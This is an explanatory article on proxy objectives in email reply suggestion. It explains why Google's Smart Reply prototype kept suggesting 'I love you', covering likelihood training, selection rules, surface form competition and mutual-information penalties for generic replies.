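# Proxy objectives in email-reply systems: why a program that predicts replies suggests “I love you”

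## How a program learns to suggest email replies

Reply suggestion is an email feature that offers a few short answers to an incoming message, any of which the user can send with a tap. Google launched a widely used version, Smart Reply, in November 2015 in its Inbox app for phones, and Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes the neural network behind it. The feature saves users from typing short replies on a phone, which is slow. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues found in *Smart Reply* (2016) that about a quarter of email replies run to 20 words or fewer, counting punctuation marks as words. In January 2026 Google updated the feature under the name Suggested Replies. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* says that the new version draws on the whole conversation and matches the way the user writes.

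The intended goal of such a feature is to suggest replies that a person is glad to send and that serve the exchange. No data set records this goal, so engineers build the system to maximise a measurable substitute, called a proxy objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) draws the same distinction for learning systems in general, between a true reward that nobody can access directly and an imperfect approximation that the system learns from. An early Smart Reply prototype suggested “I love you” in answer to almost anything, which satisfied the proxy but not the intended goal. A reply system contains more than one proxy, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the system works.

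### Pairs, probabilities and likelihood

A program that suggests replies learns from a large set of pairs, each containing a message and the reply somebody sent to it. For Smart Reply, Google's software collected these pairs from a sample of accounts. It discarded messages that were not in English, removed greetings, sign-offs and quoted text, and replaced personal names and phone numbers with placeholders. The engineers could not read the emails and saw only aggregate statistics. The final set held 238 million messages, of which 153 million had no reply, leaving roughly 85 million pairs. The unanswered messages helped to train a separate filter that decides whether to show suggestions.

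From these pairs the engineers build a model that gives a probability to every possible reply, written P(reply | message), where the bar means “given”. A table of counts would not do. In a sample of 10 million short replies, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once, and most incoming messages are new as well. The model therefore builds up the probability of a reply one word at a time:

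P(reply | message) = P(word 1 | message) × P(word 2 | message, word 1) × P(word 3 | message, words 1 and 2) × …

The last factor is the probability of a special end marker, so the model also assigns a probability to stopping. This product is an exact rule of probability. Today's large language models still use it, as Aboulalaâ (2026) describes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

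Training adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the millions or more, so that the replies people really wrote become more probable. The probability that the model gives to a reply somebody really wrote is called its likelihood. The training objective is the sum, over all pairs in the data, of

log P(reply | message).

The logarithm turns the long product into a sum of one term per word, which is easier to handle. It also heavily penalizes any model that gives a real reply a probability near zero. A program takes a small batch of pairs, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would increase the sum, adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats. Smart Reply's training went through the data set ten times.

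Suppose that ten people receive the same invitation, and six answer yes and four answer no. A model that gives “yes” the probability p earns an average score of 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, the score is −0.98 for p = 0.9, −0.69 for p = 0.5 and −0.67 for p = 0.6, which is the best possible score. So the objective rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the data, and a model that puts all its probability on the most common reply scores worse. High probability means “typical, not correct”, in Aboulalaâ's phrase. The score doesn't measure whether the recipient liked the reply or whether the sender regretted it.

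### Translating a message into its reply

Both the network that Google used in 2015 and the idea of using it for conversation came from machine translation. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) gave translation software the opening post and first reply from each of about 1.3 million Twitter conversations, treating the post as the foreign text and the reply as its translation. They did this because replies often parallel the posts they answer. For example, a post about a soup that smells gorgeous drew the reply that it must look delicious too.

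Without changes, the software mostly repeated the post it was answering. Its answer to the soup post was almost word for word the same, ending with “you smell gorgeous”. It did so because posts and their replies share words so often that these repetitions form the strongest associations in the data. Ritter and colleagues filtered out the worst cases and penalised overlap between post and reply. They then showed judges 200 posts, each with two candidate replies. The judges preferred the repaired system's reply to a real person's about 15% of the time, and to a randomly picked reply 88% of the time. The random replies came from those that occurred at least twice in the data, a baseline chosen because such replies tend to be very general.

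That system's score combined several quantities, including the probability of the reply given the message, the probability of the message given the reply, and how natural the reply was as text. The neural networks that followed used only the probability of the reply given the message. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) joined two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers that it updates at each word.

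The encoder converts an input sentence of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, 8,000 in the translation system. The decoder uses that list to give each of 80,000 vocabulary words a probability of being the first word of the output. It then takes one word as input, gives probabilities for the next, and repeats this until it reaches the end marker. The translation system scored 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system.

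Google's account of Smart Reply calls the encoder's list of numbers a "thought vector", Geoffrey Hinton's term. The vector for "Are you free tomorrow?" should lie close to the vector for "Does tomorrow work for you?", because the two call for the same answers. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes how the same kind of network can either generate an output or score an existing one. For email, scoring lets a company rank a list of vetted replies and never show users text the network composed itself.

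In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) applied the translation network to conversation with hardly any change. They trained one version on chats from an IT helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, to predict each line from the one before. Human judges compared the subtitle model's answers to 200 test questions with those of CleverBot, a well-known chatbot. They preferred the subtitle model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, and the rest were ties or disagreements. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that many of the model's answers were short and unsatisfying.

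### Three ways to pick a reply

A trained model supplies probabilities. It does not supply a reply, and somebody has to decide how to get from one to the other. That decision is the selection rule. An invented example is enough to show how much it matters. The message is “Can you come on Friday?”, every reply has exactly two words, and the model gives these probabilities:

| First word | Second word | Whole reply | Probability |
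| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure (0.5) | thanks (0.4) | Sure, thanks | 0.20 |
| Sure (0.5) | when (0.3) | Sure, when? | 0.15 |
| Sure (0.5) | where (0.3) | Sure, where? | 0.15 |
| I'll (0.4) | come (0.9) | I'll come | 0.36 |
| I'll (0.4) | check (0.1) | I'll check | 0.04 |
| Sorry (0.1) | can't (1.0) | Sorry, can't | 0.10 |

Greedy choice takes the most likely word at each step. It starts with “Sure”, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4, then adds “thanks”, producing a reply with probability 0.20. The table contains a more likely reply, but greedy choice misses it because that reply starts with a different word.

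Beam search keeps several unfinished replies at once. With a width of two, it keeps both “Sure” and “I'll”, extends each with every possible next word, and compares the five results. The most likely of these is “I'll come”, with a probability of 0.36. It is also the mode, the reply with the highest probability given the message. Beam search can miss the mode, since it may discard a reply that starts with an unlikely word, but in practice it comes close. When Kannan and colleagues searched their list of vetted replies with a width of 16, for 93% of messages the search found the same top reply as scoring every item on the list.

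Sampling means choosing each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per word, with longer pieces for more probable words. In a hundred draws, “I'll come” would appear about 36 times and “Sorry, can't” about 10 times. The draws reflect how often people in general would give each answer. This can be awkward for a single user, who is either free on Friday or not, because the model has no access to her calendar.

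According to Aboulalaâ, chat systems in 2026 mostly sample after discarding the least likely words, and have largely given up beam search. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of selection methods, that greedy choice also remains common. An email feature has the further problem of filling three slots. If it fills them with the most likely replies in the table, the user gets “I'll come”, “Sure, thanks” and a question about when or where, all of which accept the invitation.

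### Four layers

Four separate things are now in play, and the word “objective” gets used for any of them. In Smart Reply they were these:

| Layer | In Smart Reply |
| --- | --- |
| Training objective | The log-probability of the replies people wrote |
| Selection rule | Look for the likeliest replies with a beam search, then adjust the list |
| Product metric | The share of mobile replies that use a suggestion, and the share of suggestions that users click |
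| Intended goal | Replies a person is glad to send and that serve the exchange |

The 2015 network learned from replies that people had typed themselves, not from clicks. Predicting what people write, picking the single most likely reply and collecting clicks are different proxies for the goal in the bottom row, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Kannan and colleagues' model did well on perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible candidates a model leaves open for each next word. It scored 17.0, against 31.4 for an older kind of language model. But they warned that perplexity did not measure the job they cared about, which was ranking whole replies, so they also tested how often the reply a person really sent was among the model's top ten. It was there 48.3% of the time, compared with 32.1% for a list of the most common replies, given in the same order for every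 message. The network had clearly learned something from the messages, but the fixed list reached two thirds of its score without using the message at all.

Smart Reply's selection rule included a component that kept its three suggestions from all meaning the same thing. When the engineers switched this component off and showed the three highest-scoring replies, without changing the network or its training, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms.

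Clicks are an engagement metric, a count of user actions that a company uses to judge or train a system. The click-through rate, also called the conversion rate, is the share of times that a user clicks one of the suggestions shown. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement as behaviour “thought to correlate with value”, so the correlation is an assumption and may not hold. A click on a suggested reply is decent evidence that the reply was good enough to send. It is much weaker evidence that the user would not have written something better, and it provides no information about the recipient.

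In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an out-group, which users said made them feel worse. This shows that the correlation between a proxy and what users want can fail, but ranking a feed is a different task from suggesting a reply, so it remains unclear how badly the correlation fails for email.

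Whether a higher engagement score is better depends on the product. One common metric for chatbots is the number of turns in a conversation. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) lists it as something to minimise for an assistant that books restaurants, where a long conversation means slow service, and as something to maximise for a social chatbot such as Microsoft's XiaoIce.

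The training objective is no more reliable than clicks as a proxy for the goal. Vinyals and Le wrote in their abstract that their model conversed well “despite optimizing the wrong objective function”. They argued that predicting the next line does not capture the purpose of conversation, which is to exchange information, usually with a longer-term aim. The 2015 reply network learned only from what people had already written, whereas later systems train directly on users' reactions or on a reward model, a second network that predicts those reactions.

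## 2015: Google's prototype suggests “I love you” for almost any email

Greg Corrado, a Google researcher who worked on Smart Reply, described how its prototype was developed in a post on Google's research blog on 3 November 2015, shortly before the feature's public release. Some months earlier, Bálint Miklós, an engineer on the Gmail team, had asked him whether a program could spot emails that needed only a short answer and draft a few for the user to choose from. Corrado answered that this sounded too much like passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to pass for a person. But he had already collaborated on spam detection and on sorting email into categories, so they tried it. Anjuli Kannan, an engineer on Corrado's team, took on adapting the ideas behind Vinyals and Le's research chatbot to email.

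Google had advertised much the same product as an April Fools' joke in 2009, according to The New Yorker's *Google's New Autoreply Sounds Great!!!!* (2015). The joke product, Gmail Autopilot, would read and answer a user's mail unaided. Alex Gawley, Gmail's product manager, told the magazine that the company began taking the idea seriously in early 2015. Neural networks were getting better at language, and Americans were reading 53% of their email on mobile devices, up from 8% in 2011.

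Corrado compared building the system without reading anybody's mail to solving a puzzle blindfolded. The engineers saw statistics only on anonymised sentences that occurred across many users. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that this made it harder to check the model's quality and to find bugs. Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Google's New AI Will Reply to Your Emails* that the researchers could check the replies only on their own email. A list of frequent sentences can show that people often write “I love you”, but somebody has to see the suggestion next to the message to notice that a program is offering the phrase in answer to a meeting request.

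### Two faults in the prototype

One fault was repetition. The network's three most likely replies could be “How about tomorrow?”, “Wanna get together tomorrow?” and “I suggest we meet tomorrow.” Kannan and colleagues give a longer list for the message “Can you join tomorrow's meeting?” Before any correction, nine of the top ten replies accepted the invitation, and the tenth was “What time?” Two of the nine differed only in whether they ended with a full stop or an exclamation mark. Google dealt with this by using a system from Sujith Ravi's team that groups replies by meaning.

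The other fault was that the prototype suggested “I love you” in reply to, in Corrado's words, “seemingly anything”. The engineers concluded that “the system was doing exactly what we'd trained it to do”, which was to generate likely replies. “Thanks”, “Sounds good” and “I love you” are all very common in email, so the network defaulted to them when it was uncertain. The engineers fixed this by adjusting each reply's score for how common the reply is in general.

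According to Gawley's account in The New Yorker, “I love you” was the prototype's most common suggestion, which puzzled the team at first. The model had no information about the relationship between sender and recipient, so it offered the same replies whether the user was writing to a boss or a sibling. The phrase tended to appear when an email gave no strong signal about how to answer it. Gawley also said that Google's internal testers were very affectionate, and that people at the company say “I love you” a lot.

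Corrado wrote about replies in general, while Gawley talked about Google's own staff, and neither said exactly whose email the prototype was trained on. In either case, the network had correctly learned that people often write “I love you”. The phrase was certainly common in the data for the finished system. Kannan and colleagues sorted replies into groups by meaning, and they give “thanks”, “i love you” and “sounds good” as examples of groups they picked from the most frequent messages.

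In 2018, Ajit Varma, a director of product management at Google, told the Wall Street Journal about a third error. According to 9to5Google's report on the story, engineers working on the prototype had noticed that the algorithm identified “Sent from my iPhone” as a popular response to emails. Apple's email app adds that line to outgoing messages by default, so it appears often in the data.

The suggestion “Sent from my iPhone” had a slightly different cause. People write “I love you” to each other and mean it, but a phone adds “Sent from my iPhone” automatically. The training objective rewards the model for predicting whatever text the data set records as the reply, including this line. The filter that removes sign-offs from Smart Reply's training data is the obvious remedy, although Varma did not say how the engineers fixed the problem.

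### How later accounts changed the story

*Inappropriate Gmail Smart Reply Suggestions*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures called the AI Incident Database, alleges that Google “developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed Gmail users”. According to a longer description in the database, Gmail users told Google in 2015 that Smart Reply suggested “I love you” too often, and the company changed its algorithm in response.

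If Google's own account is accurate, this can't be right, because the public had no chance to complain about “I love you” before Google fixed it. Corrado's post described the fault as already fixed and announced that the feature would roll out later that week. *A new source of jokes* (2015), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, supports this order of events. The blogger quotes Corrado's post and then complains that the Inbox app on his own phone does not offer Smart Reply yet.

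The mistake probably goes back to Google's product announcement, which Miklós wrote and Google published on the same day as Corrado's post. Miklós told users that the replies they chose, or didn't choose, would help improve later suggestions. As an example, he said that “I love you” had been a common suggestion when Google tested the feature internally, and that “Googler feedback” had since made the feature safe for work. Googlers are Google employees, but a reader could easily take them for users.

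The prototype learned its habit from training “to predict likely responses”, as Corrado wrote. The same passage could also be misread as saying that the habit came from clicks. Neither announcement explains what effect the employees' feedback had. Most likely it alerted the engineers to the problem, and they then analysed it and changed the scoring. Clicks became important only after the product launched.

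The database also gives conflicting dates for the incident:

| Part of the database entry | When the incident happened |
| --- | --- |
| Headline date | 3 November 2015 |
| First set of classifications (CSETv0) | From 1 January 2015 to 1 January 2018 |
| Second set (CSETv1) | 3 November 2017, marked as an estimate |
| Third set (MIT), assigned by software | Before deployment |

The headline date is the day Google published its two posts. Only the label assigned by software matches Google's account. The entry also rates the system's autonomy as "High", which the database defines as having no human involved in carrying out the action. "Low" autonomy, defined as supporting a decision that a person makes, fits much better because Smart Reply sends nothing until the user taps a suggestion. The entry rates the severity as negligible, which seems fair.

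Press reports introduced errors. Varma had said that the engineers fixed the iPhone problem before the line became a suggested reply. But Business Insider's *Google changed Gmail's Smart Reply after AI kept suggesting I love you* (2018) reported that the software kept suggesting the line, and Daily Mail's *Google tweaked its Smart Reply feature* (2018) reported that the algorithms “began suggesting it as a reply”. Both articles drew on the same Wall Street Journal story. The Escapist, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, reported that Smart Reply now adjusted “I love you” according to how often the user said it to particular people. Corrado described only a correction for how common a reply was in general.

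The case also appears in the research literature on AI safety. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists it in a timeline of AI failures as “Automated email reply generator created inappropriate responses”. The entry's only source is Google's announcement, and the timeline doesn't mention that the program was a prototype. Other entries include a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983 and a factory robot that killed a man in 2015.

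### One meaning, many wordings

Corrado's explanation, that “I love you” is very common, doesn't fully explain why the network, which took the message into account, didn't suggest a more suitable reply. A reply can be common in general but unlikely as a response to a particular message. Google published none of the prototype's probabilities, so any fuller explanation is a reconstruction. An example with invented numbers shows how the network could have come to suggest “I love you” anyway.

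The message is “My train is delayed, I'll be home around eight.” Suppose that the model spreads its probability like this:

| Kind of reply | Number of wordings | Probability of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledging the delay (“OK, see you at eight”) | 60 | 1% | 60% |
| Offering to help (“Want me to pick you up?”) | 25 | 1% | 25% |
| “I love you” | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| “Thanks” | 1 | 2% | 2% |
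| Everything else | many | below 1% | 10% |

The model's predictions fit the email well, with 85% of the probability going to replies about the train. A reply drawn at random from the model would be one of these 85 times in 100, and “I love you” only 3 times. But a rule that selects the single most likely string of words compares individual replies, with probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%, so it ranks “I love you” first and “Thanks” second. Only one of the three suggestions is about the train.

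The rule compares strings, not meanings. There are dozens of ways to say that you have read the message and will see the sender at eight, and each gets a small share of the total probability. People nearly always write “I love you” with the same three words, so nearly all of its probability goes to one string. This may also explain why “I love you” beat “Thanks”, which one would expect to be more common in office email. People also write “Thanks!”, “Thank you” and many longer versions, which divide the probability between them. Google never explained the ranking, so this is a guess.

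The same comparison of strings can also explain why the suggestions were nearly identical. When a message asks directly about a meeting, acceptance is so likely that several wordings of "yes" can each be more probable than any stock phrase, and they fill all three slots. If the answer is more open, the probability is divided among many different replies, and a stock phrase becomes the most probable string. On this reading, both faults have the same cause, and which one appears depends on the message.

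In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) later named this splitting of probability “surface form competition” and studied it in multiple-choice questions, where a program picks the option to which a language model gives the highest probability. One question asks for the most populous nation in North America. Offered “USA” and “Canada”, OpenAI's model GPT-3 picks the right answer. When “USA” is reworded as “U.S. of A.”, it picks Canada, because hardly anybody writes “U.S. of A.” They also note that such models often give high probability to generic wrong answers such as “I don't know”.

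Holtzman and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the competition. In one data set, each question gives a statement, such as that a bar closed, and asks which of two causes is more plausible. Normally the program compares the probability of each cause given the statement, so it scores two different strings. The researchers reversed this and compared the probability of the statement given each cause. The program then scored the same string both times, so an unusual wording could no longer lower one option's score. All the scoring methods they compared did well in this setting.

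Competition between wordings does not always change the result. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition by adding up, for each listed answer, the probability of every string with the same meaning, then subtracting the probability of the listed string. In the train example, if a list of permitted replies contained just one of the 60 acknowledgements, the other 59 would hold 59% of the probability. The paper also gives a condition under which competition is harmless, which is that all the strings outside the list together hold less probability than the gap between the top two answers on it. The example is far from meeting this condition, because the gap between “I love you” and the one listed acknowledgement is at most 2 percentage points.

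### Why a perfect model would do the same

A larger or better-trained network could make the same suggestion, because the train example doesn't depend on the model being wrong. Suppose that, of all the people who ever receive this message, 3% really do answer “I love you” and 1% send each of the 85 specific replies. A model that reports these frequencies correctly is perfectly calibrated, and its most likely string is still “I love you”.

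Further training would not help either, because the training objective rewards accurate frequencies. If we cut “I love you” and “Thanks” to 1% each and shared the spare 3 percentage points among the 85 specific wordings, each of those would rise to about 1.04%. The model would then make a better suggestion, because a specific reply would rank first, but its average log-probability for the replies people really write would fall by about 0.017. Training on enough data would therefore undo the improvement.

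Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, prove a general version of this point (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, means choosing the most likely output). They consider a task whose good outputs are all equally likely, but where a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε) divided by the number of good outputs, and each bad one ε/10. For a short sentence with 20 correct translations, a good output is the most likely as long as ε is less than one third. For the abstract of a scientific paper, with perhaps 2<sup>100</sup> acceptable versions, ε has to be below 7.9 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. If even one training abstract in a trillion is bad, the most likely output is a bad one, although random draws from the same model would almost never produce it.

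Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors, meaning that they vary so little that each one can outrank any single good output. “Sent from my iPhone” is an example, since it is noise in the data and its wording never changes. “I love you” is not noise, because people sent it and meant it, but its fixed wording gives it the same advantage. The more ways there are to give a good answer, the less common a fixed phrase needs to be to outrank each of them, so this selection rule works especially badly for conversation.

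Both Corrado and Gawley said that “I love you” appeared when the system was unsure, and the train example can show why uncertainty makes the problem worse. Suppose a vague email could be about any of ten equally likely topics. Each topic has its own 85 suitable replies, which would each have a probability of 1% if the model could identify the topic. Because it can't, each gets 0.1%. “I love you” suits all ten topics equally badly and keeps its 3%, so it goes from being three times as likely as any specific reply to 30 times as likely. This results from averaging over the possible topics and doesn't require a hedging strategy, although Corrado called the phrase a safe bet and The New Yorker wrote that the machine “hedged its bets”.

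Uncertainty about the sender causes a different problem. Suppose that half of the people who write that their train is late are writing to a partner, who answers “I love you” 6% of the time, and half are writing to a flatmate, who never does. A model without information about the relationship gives the phrase a probability of 3%, which is correct on average, and the selection rule then suggests it to everybody. The flatmates' top suggestion is therefore a reply that none of them would send. Google could have reduced this problem by giving the model information about who was writing to whom, but partners would still have seen “I love you” as the top suggestion whenever the message was about a train.

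### Universal replies

Other researchers who built chatbots in the same way also kept getting generic replies, such as “I don't know” and “That's great!” Some suspected that the cause was a difference between conversation and translation, the task for which the network was invented. A sentence has only a few good translations, all similar to one another, whereas a message can have many good replies with nothing in common.

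Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested this idea by altering a translation task so that, as in conversation, an input could have many plausible answers. Their translation system began to produce short and less meaningful sentences too. Translation systems don't normally do this, so the result is good evidence that having many plausible answers is enough to cause the problem.

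Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, tried to derive the effect mathematically. “Universal reply” is their term for a generic reply, and they define it by two properties: it consists entirely of very common words, and the number of messages it answers grows in proportion to the size of the data set. They split the model's task into choosing a set of words and putting them in order:

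log P(reply | message) = log P(words | message) + log P(reply | words, message)

The split is exact because a reply determines which words it contains. For the first term, suppose a message has K different valid replies. Wu and colleagues treat the words as independent and conclude that the model does best by giving each word a probability in proportion to how often it occurs across the K replies. Their example is a post proposing to add the film *Metropolis* to a list. The replies include praise for the film, a mention of its director and a question about whether it comes from a book. Words like “I” and “film” recur in several replies, while “director” and “background” appear in one each, so the model gives the common words higher probabilities. They also find that the probability of any one reply is limited to roughly 1/K, which follows from the fact that the probabilities of the K replies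 add up to at most 1. In translation, K is close to 1, so the limit hardly matters.

One line of the published derivation mistakenly counts each word only once, however many replies contain it. On that count, the best strategy would be to make all the words equally probable. Counting a word once for every reply that contains it corrects the argument and gives the conclusion that Wu and colleagues state.

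For the second term, they find that the probability of arranging the chosen words into a particular specific reply is roughly

q / (q + Kε)

where q is the probability of that arrangement when the message is ignored, and ε is a very small number. Since K and ε are fixed, the only way to raise this quantity is to raise q. Training on word order therefore teaches the model mostly to write grammatical sentences, and adds little about which sentence suits the message.

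For this second result, Wu and colleagues make the strong assumption that a universal reply turns up more and more often as the data set grows, while any other reply turns up a fixed number of times. In reality, any reply that people send regularly will turn up more often in a larger sample. The assumption does reasonably describe a data set of a given size, in which most specific replies are rare. Their training set had about 6 million pairs and 4.5 million different replies, so the average reply occurred only 1.33 times. But the derivation suggests a tendency rather than proving that such models ignore the message. Smart Reply's network clearly did not ignore it, since it ranked people's real replies much better than a fixed list of common ones did.

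Wu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem during training. For each message in their data from the Chinese social network Douban, they also picked replies at random from the whole data set. They added a penalty to the training objective whenever the model failed to give the real reply a clearly higher probability than a random one. Universal replies are common, so they are often picked at random, and the penalty lowers their probability.

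Three annotators judged ten replies from each model to each of 100 messages. They rated 27.0% of the standard model's replies as relevant and informative, and 36.4% of the repaired model's. The share rated merely usable, which includes the universal replies, fell from 20.5% to 15.4%. The annotators judged 52.5% of the standard model's replies irrelevant or badly written, and still 48.2% of the repaired model's.

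An existing correction for generic replies, which changes how the program picks a reply but not how it is trained, raised the informative share only to 28.2%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the problem stems from training, not from the search for a reply. Their results partly support this. The repaired model also predicted real replies better, with a lower perplexity (85.6 compared with 110.0), so the standard model must have had errors that better training could remove. But even a model with no errors would put “I love you” first in the train example if the program selected the most likely string.

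## 2015–2016: Penalising replies that would fit any message

In October 2015, shortly before Google described its prototype, a team at Microsoft Research reported much the same fault in chatbots. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network similar to Vinyals and Le's on film subtitles. When they gave it the message “What is your name?”, the top reply was “I don't know”. The words of that reply had an average probability of about 0.40, while those of “My name is Robert” and “My name is John” averaged about 0.21, so these replies ranked much lower. Film characters have many names, so the probability is divided among many answers, as it is among the acknowledgements in the train example.

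The phrase “I don't know” occurs in 0.45% of the training sentences, yet four stock replies made up 32% of those the network generated: “Oh my god”, “I don't think that is a good idea”, “I don't know” and “I don't know what you are talking about”. The first figure counts one phrase and the second counts four whole replies, but the gap is far too wide for that difference to explain it. The network usually had a reasonable answer to “How are you doing?” but fell back on the stock replies when a message was more complicated.

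### Scoring a reply against its own popularity

Li and colleagues suspected that the trouble came from considering only how probable a reply is given the message. They added a penalty for replies that are probable whatever the message:

score = log P(reply | message) − λ log P(reply)

P(reply) is the prior probability of the reply, and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the rule picks the most likely reply, as before. With λ = 1, the score becomes

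log [ P(reply | message) / P(reply) ]

which is the pointwise mutual information of the message and the reply. It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If a message makes a reply no more likely than usual, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero.

The train example from the previous section needs only some prior probabilities, which are again invented:

| Reply | Probability given the message | Prior probability | Ratio |
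| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| “I love you” | 3% | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| “Thanks” | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |
| “OK, see you at eight” | 1% | 0.02% | 50 |

The news about the train hardly changes the chance that somebody answers “I love you”, and it halves the chance of “Thanks”. It makes “OK, see you at eight” 50 times more likely than usual, so with λ = 1 this reply scores by far the highest.

A much weaker penalty is enough to rank “OK, see you at eight” above “I love you”. “OK, see you at eight” is 3 times less likely given the message but 125 times less common overall, so it scores higher once 125<sup>λ</sup> exceeds 3. This happens when λ is greater than log 3 / log 125, or about 0.23.

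Vague messages need a stronger penalty. In the earlier example, where an email could be about any of ten topics, "I love you" was 30 times as likely as any specific reply. With the same priors, a specific reply ranks above it only if λ exceeds about 0.70. A penalty that fixes the suggestions for clear messages can therefore leave the stock phrases in place for vague ones, where Google's engineers had noticed them.

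Setting λ to 1 for every message can stop the score from favouring correct spelling. Suppose that for every hundred people who write "OK, see you at eight" correctly, one person misspells it, whatever message they are answering. The misspelled version is 100 times rarer given the message and also 100 times rarer overall, so its ratio is still 50 and both versions get the same score. The correct spelling scores higher when λ is below 1, and the misspelling scores higher when λ is above 1.

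*Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023), a survey of such repairs, uses almost the same ratio to define a generic reply. A reply is generic if it is about as probable after other messages picked at random as it is after the message it answers.

### Two ways to calculate the score

One version of the repair subtracts the second term directly. It gets P(reply) from a language model, a program that predicts text, without showing it the message. However, a language model gives high probability to any fluent sentence as well as to stock phrases, so the method also penalises good grammar.

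This should do no harm while λ is below 1, because an ungrammatical reply should lose more from the first term than it gains from the second. But Li and colleagues found that the first term did not always penalise ungrammatical replies enough, so the program sometimes chose them.

The ungrammatical stretches tended to come late in replies, especially long ones. Li and colleagues explain that the network predicts each word from both the message and the words it has already produced, and that the message has less influence as the reply gets longer. Near the end, the network is predicting from much the same information as the language model, so subtracting the language model's score from the network's removes most of the preference for fluent text and adds little that is specific to the message.

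The opening words matter more, because a reply that starts with “I don't” has few ways to continue. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, up to a cut-off γ:

penalty = λ × [ log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … up to word γ ]

Their published formula multiplies the later probabilities by zero, which would make the whole product zero, but the text shows that they meant to leave those words out. They also tried a penalty that faded gradually, and it worked no better. Since every extra word lowers the probability of a reply, they added a small reward for length.

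The other version avoids the language model by using Bayes' theorem, which gives

log P(reply) = log P(reply | message) + log P(message) − log P(message | reply)

Substituting this into the score produces

(1 − λ) log P(reply | message) + λ log P(message | reply) − λ log P(message)

The last term is the same for every candidate reply, so the program can ignore it. The middle term rewards replies from which somebody could guess the message. For example, “OK, see you at eight” suggests that the message was about an arrival or an appointment, while “I don't know” gives almost no clue.

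To calculate this term, Li and colleagues trained a second network on the same pairs with the messages and replies swapped. This network can score only finished replies, so the program first generates a list of candidates with the ordinary network and then re-ranks them. The candidates are mostly grammatical, which solves the problem of the first version, but re-ranking doesn't help if every candidate is dull. Li and colleagues used a beam search with a width of 200 to get long lists, though reducing the width to 20 made little difference.

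*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li's doctoral dissertation, describes how the candidates from a beam search often differ only in punctuation or small changes to a word. It also describes a modified search that lowers the score of every continuation of an unfinished reply except the best one. For example, if the search has kept "he" and "it", an ordinary search might continue only with "he is" and "he has". The modified search is more likely to keep "he is" and "it is", which preserves two different openings.

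### What the penalty changed

Li and colleagues tested their repair on film dialogue and on Twitter conversations:

| Data | Selection rule | BLEU | Distinct-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film dialogue | Most likely reply | 1.28 | .0056 |
| Film dialogue | Subtracting a language model | 1.74 | .0184 |
| Film dialogue | Re-ranking | 1.44 | .0103 |
| Twitter | Most likely reply | 4.31 | .023 |
| Twitter | Subtracting a language model | 4.86 | .033 |
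| Twitter | Re-ranking | 5.22 | .051 |

Re-ranking did worse on the films, probably because the ordinary network's candidates there were so uniformly dull. The dissertation, however, gives different BLEU scores for the film data: 7.16 for the most likely reply, 7.60 for subtraction and 8.26 for re-ranking. Both sets of results show an improvement over the most likely reply, but only in the dissertation's does re-ranking beat subtraction.

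Distinct-1 is the number of different words in all the generated replies, divided by the total number of words. Subtracting a language model raised the variety from 56 different words per 10,000 generated (a score of .0056) to 184. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) point out in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* that the measure depends on the size of the test. A longer text repeats more of its vocabulary, even when people write it. The ratio therefore falls as the sample grows, so only scores from the same test data are comparable.

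Measuring variety also doesn't show whether replies are relevant. When Csaky and colleagues answered test messages with replies drawn at random from their training data, distinct-1 was .0577, higher than the .0488 for the replies people had really given.

BLEU, which measures word overlap with what a person wrote, works acceptably for translation, but a message in a conversation can have many good replies with no words in common. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone suggesting a trip to see a film. The real reply was a refusal, so a model that accepted and named a film would score zero.

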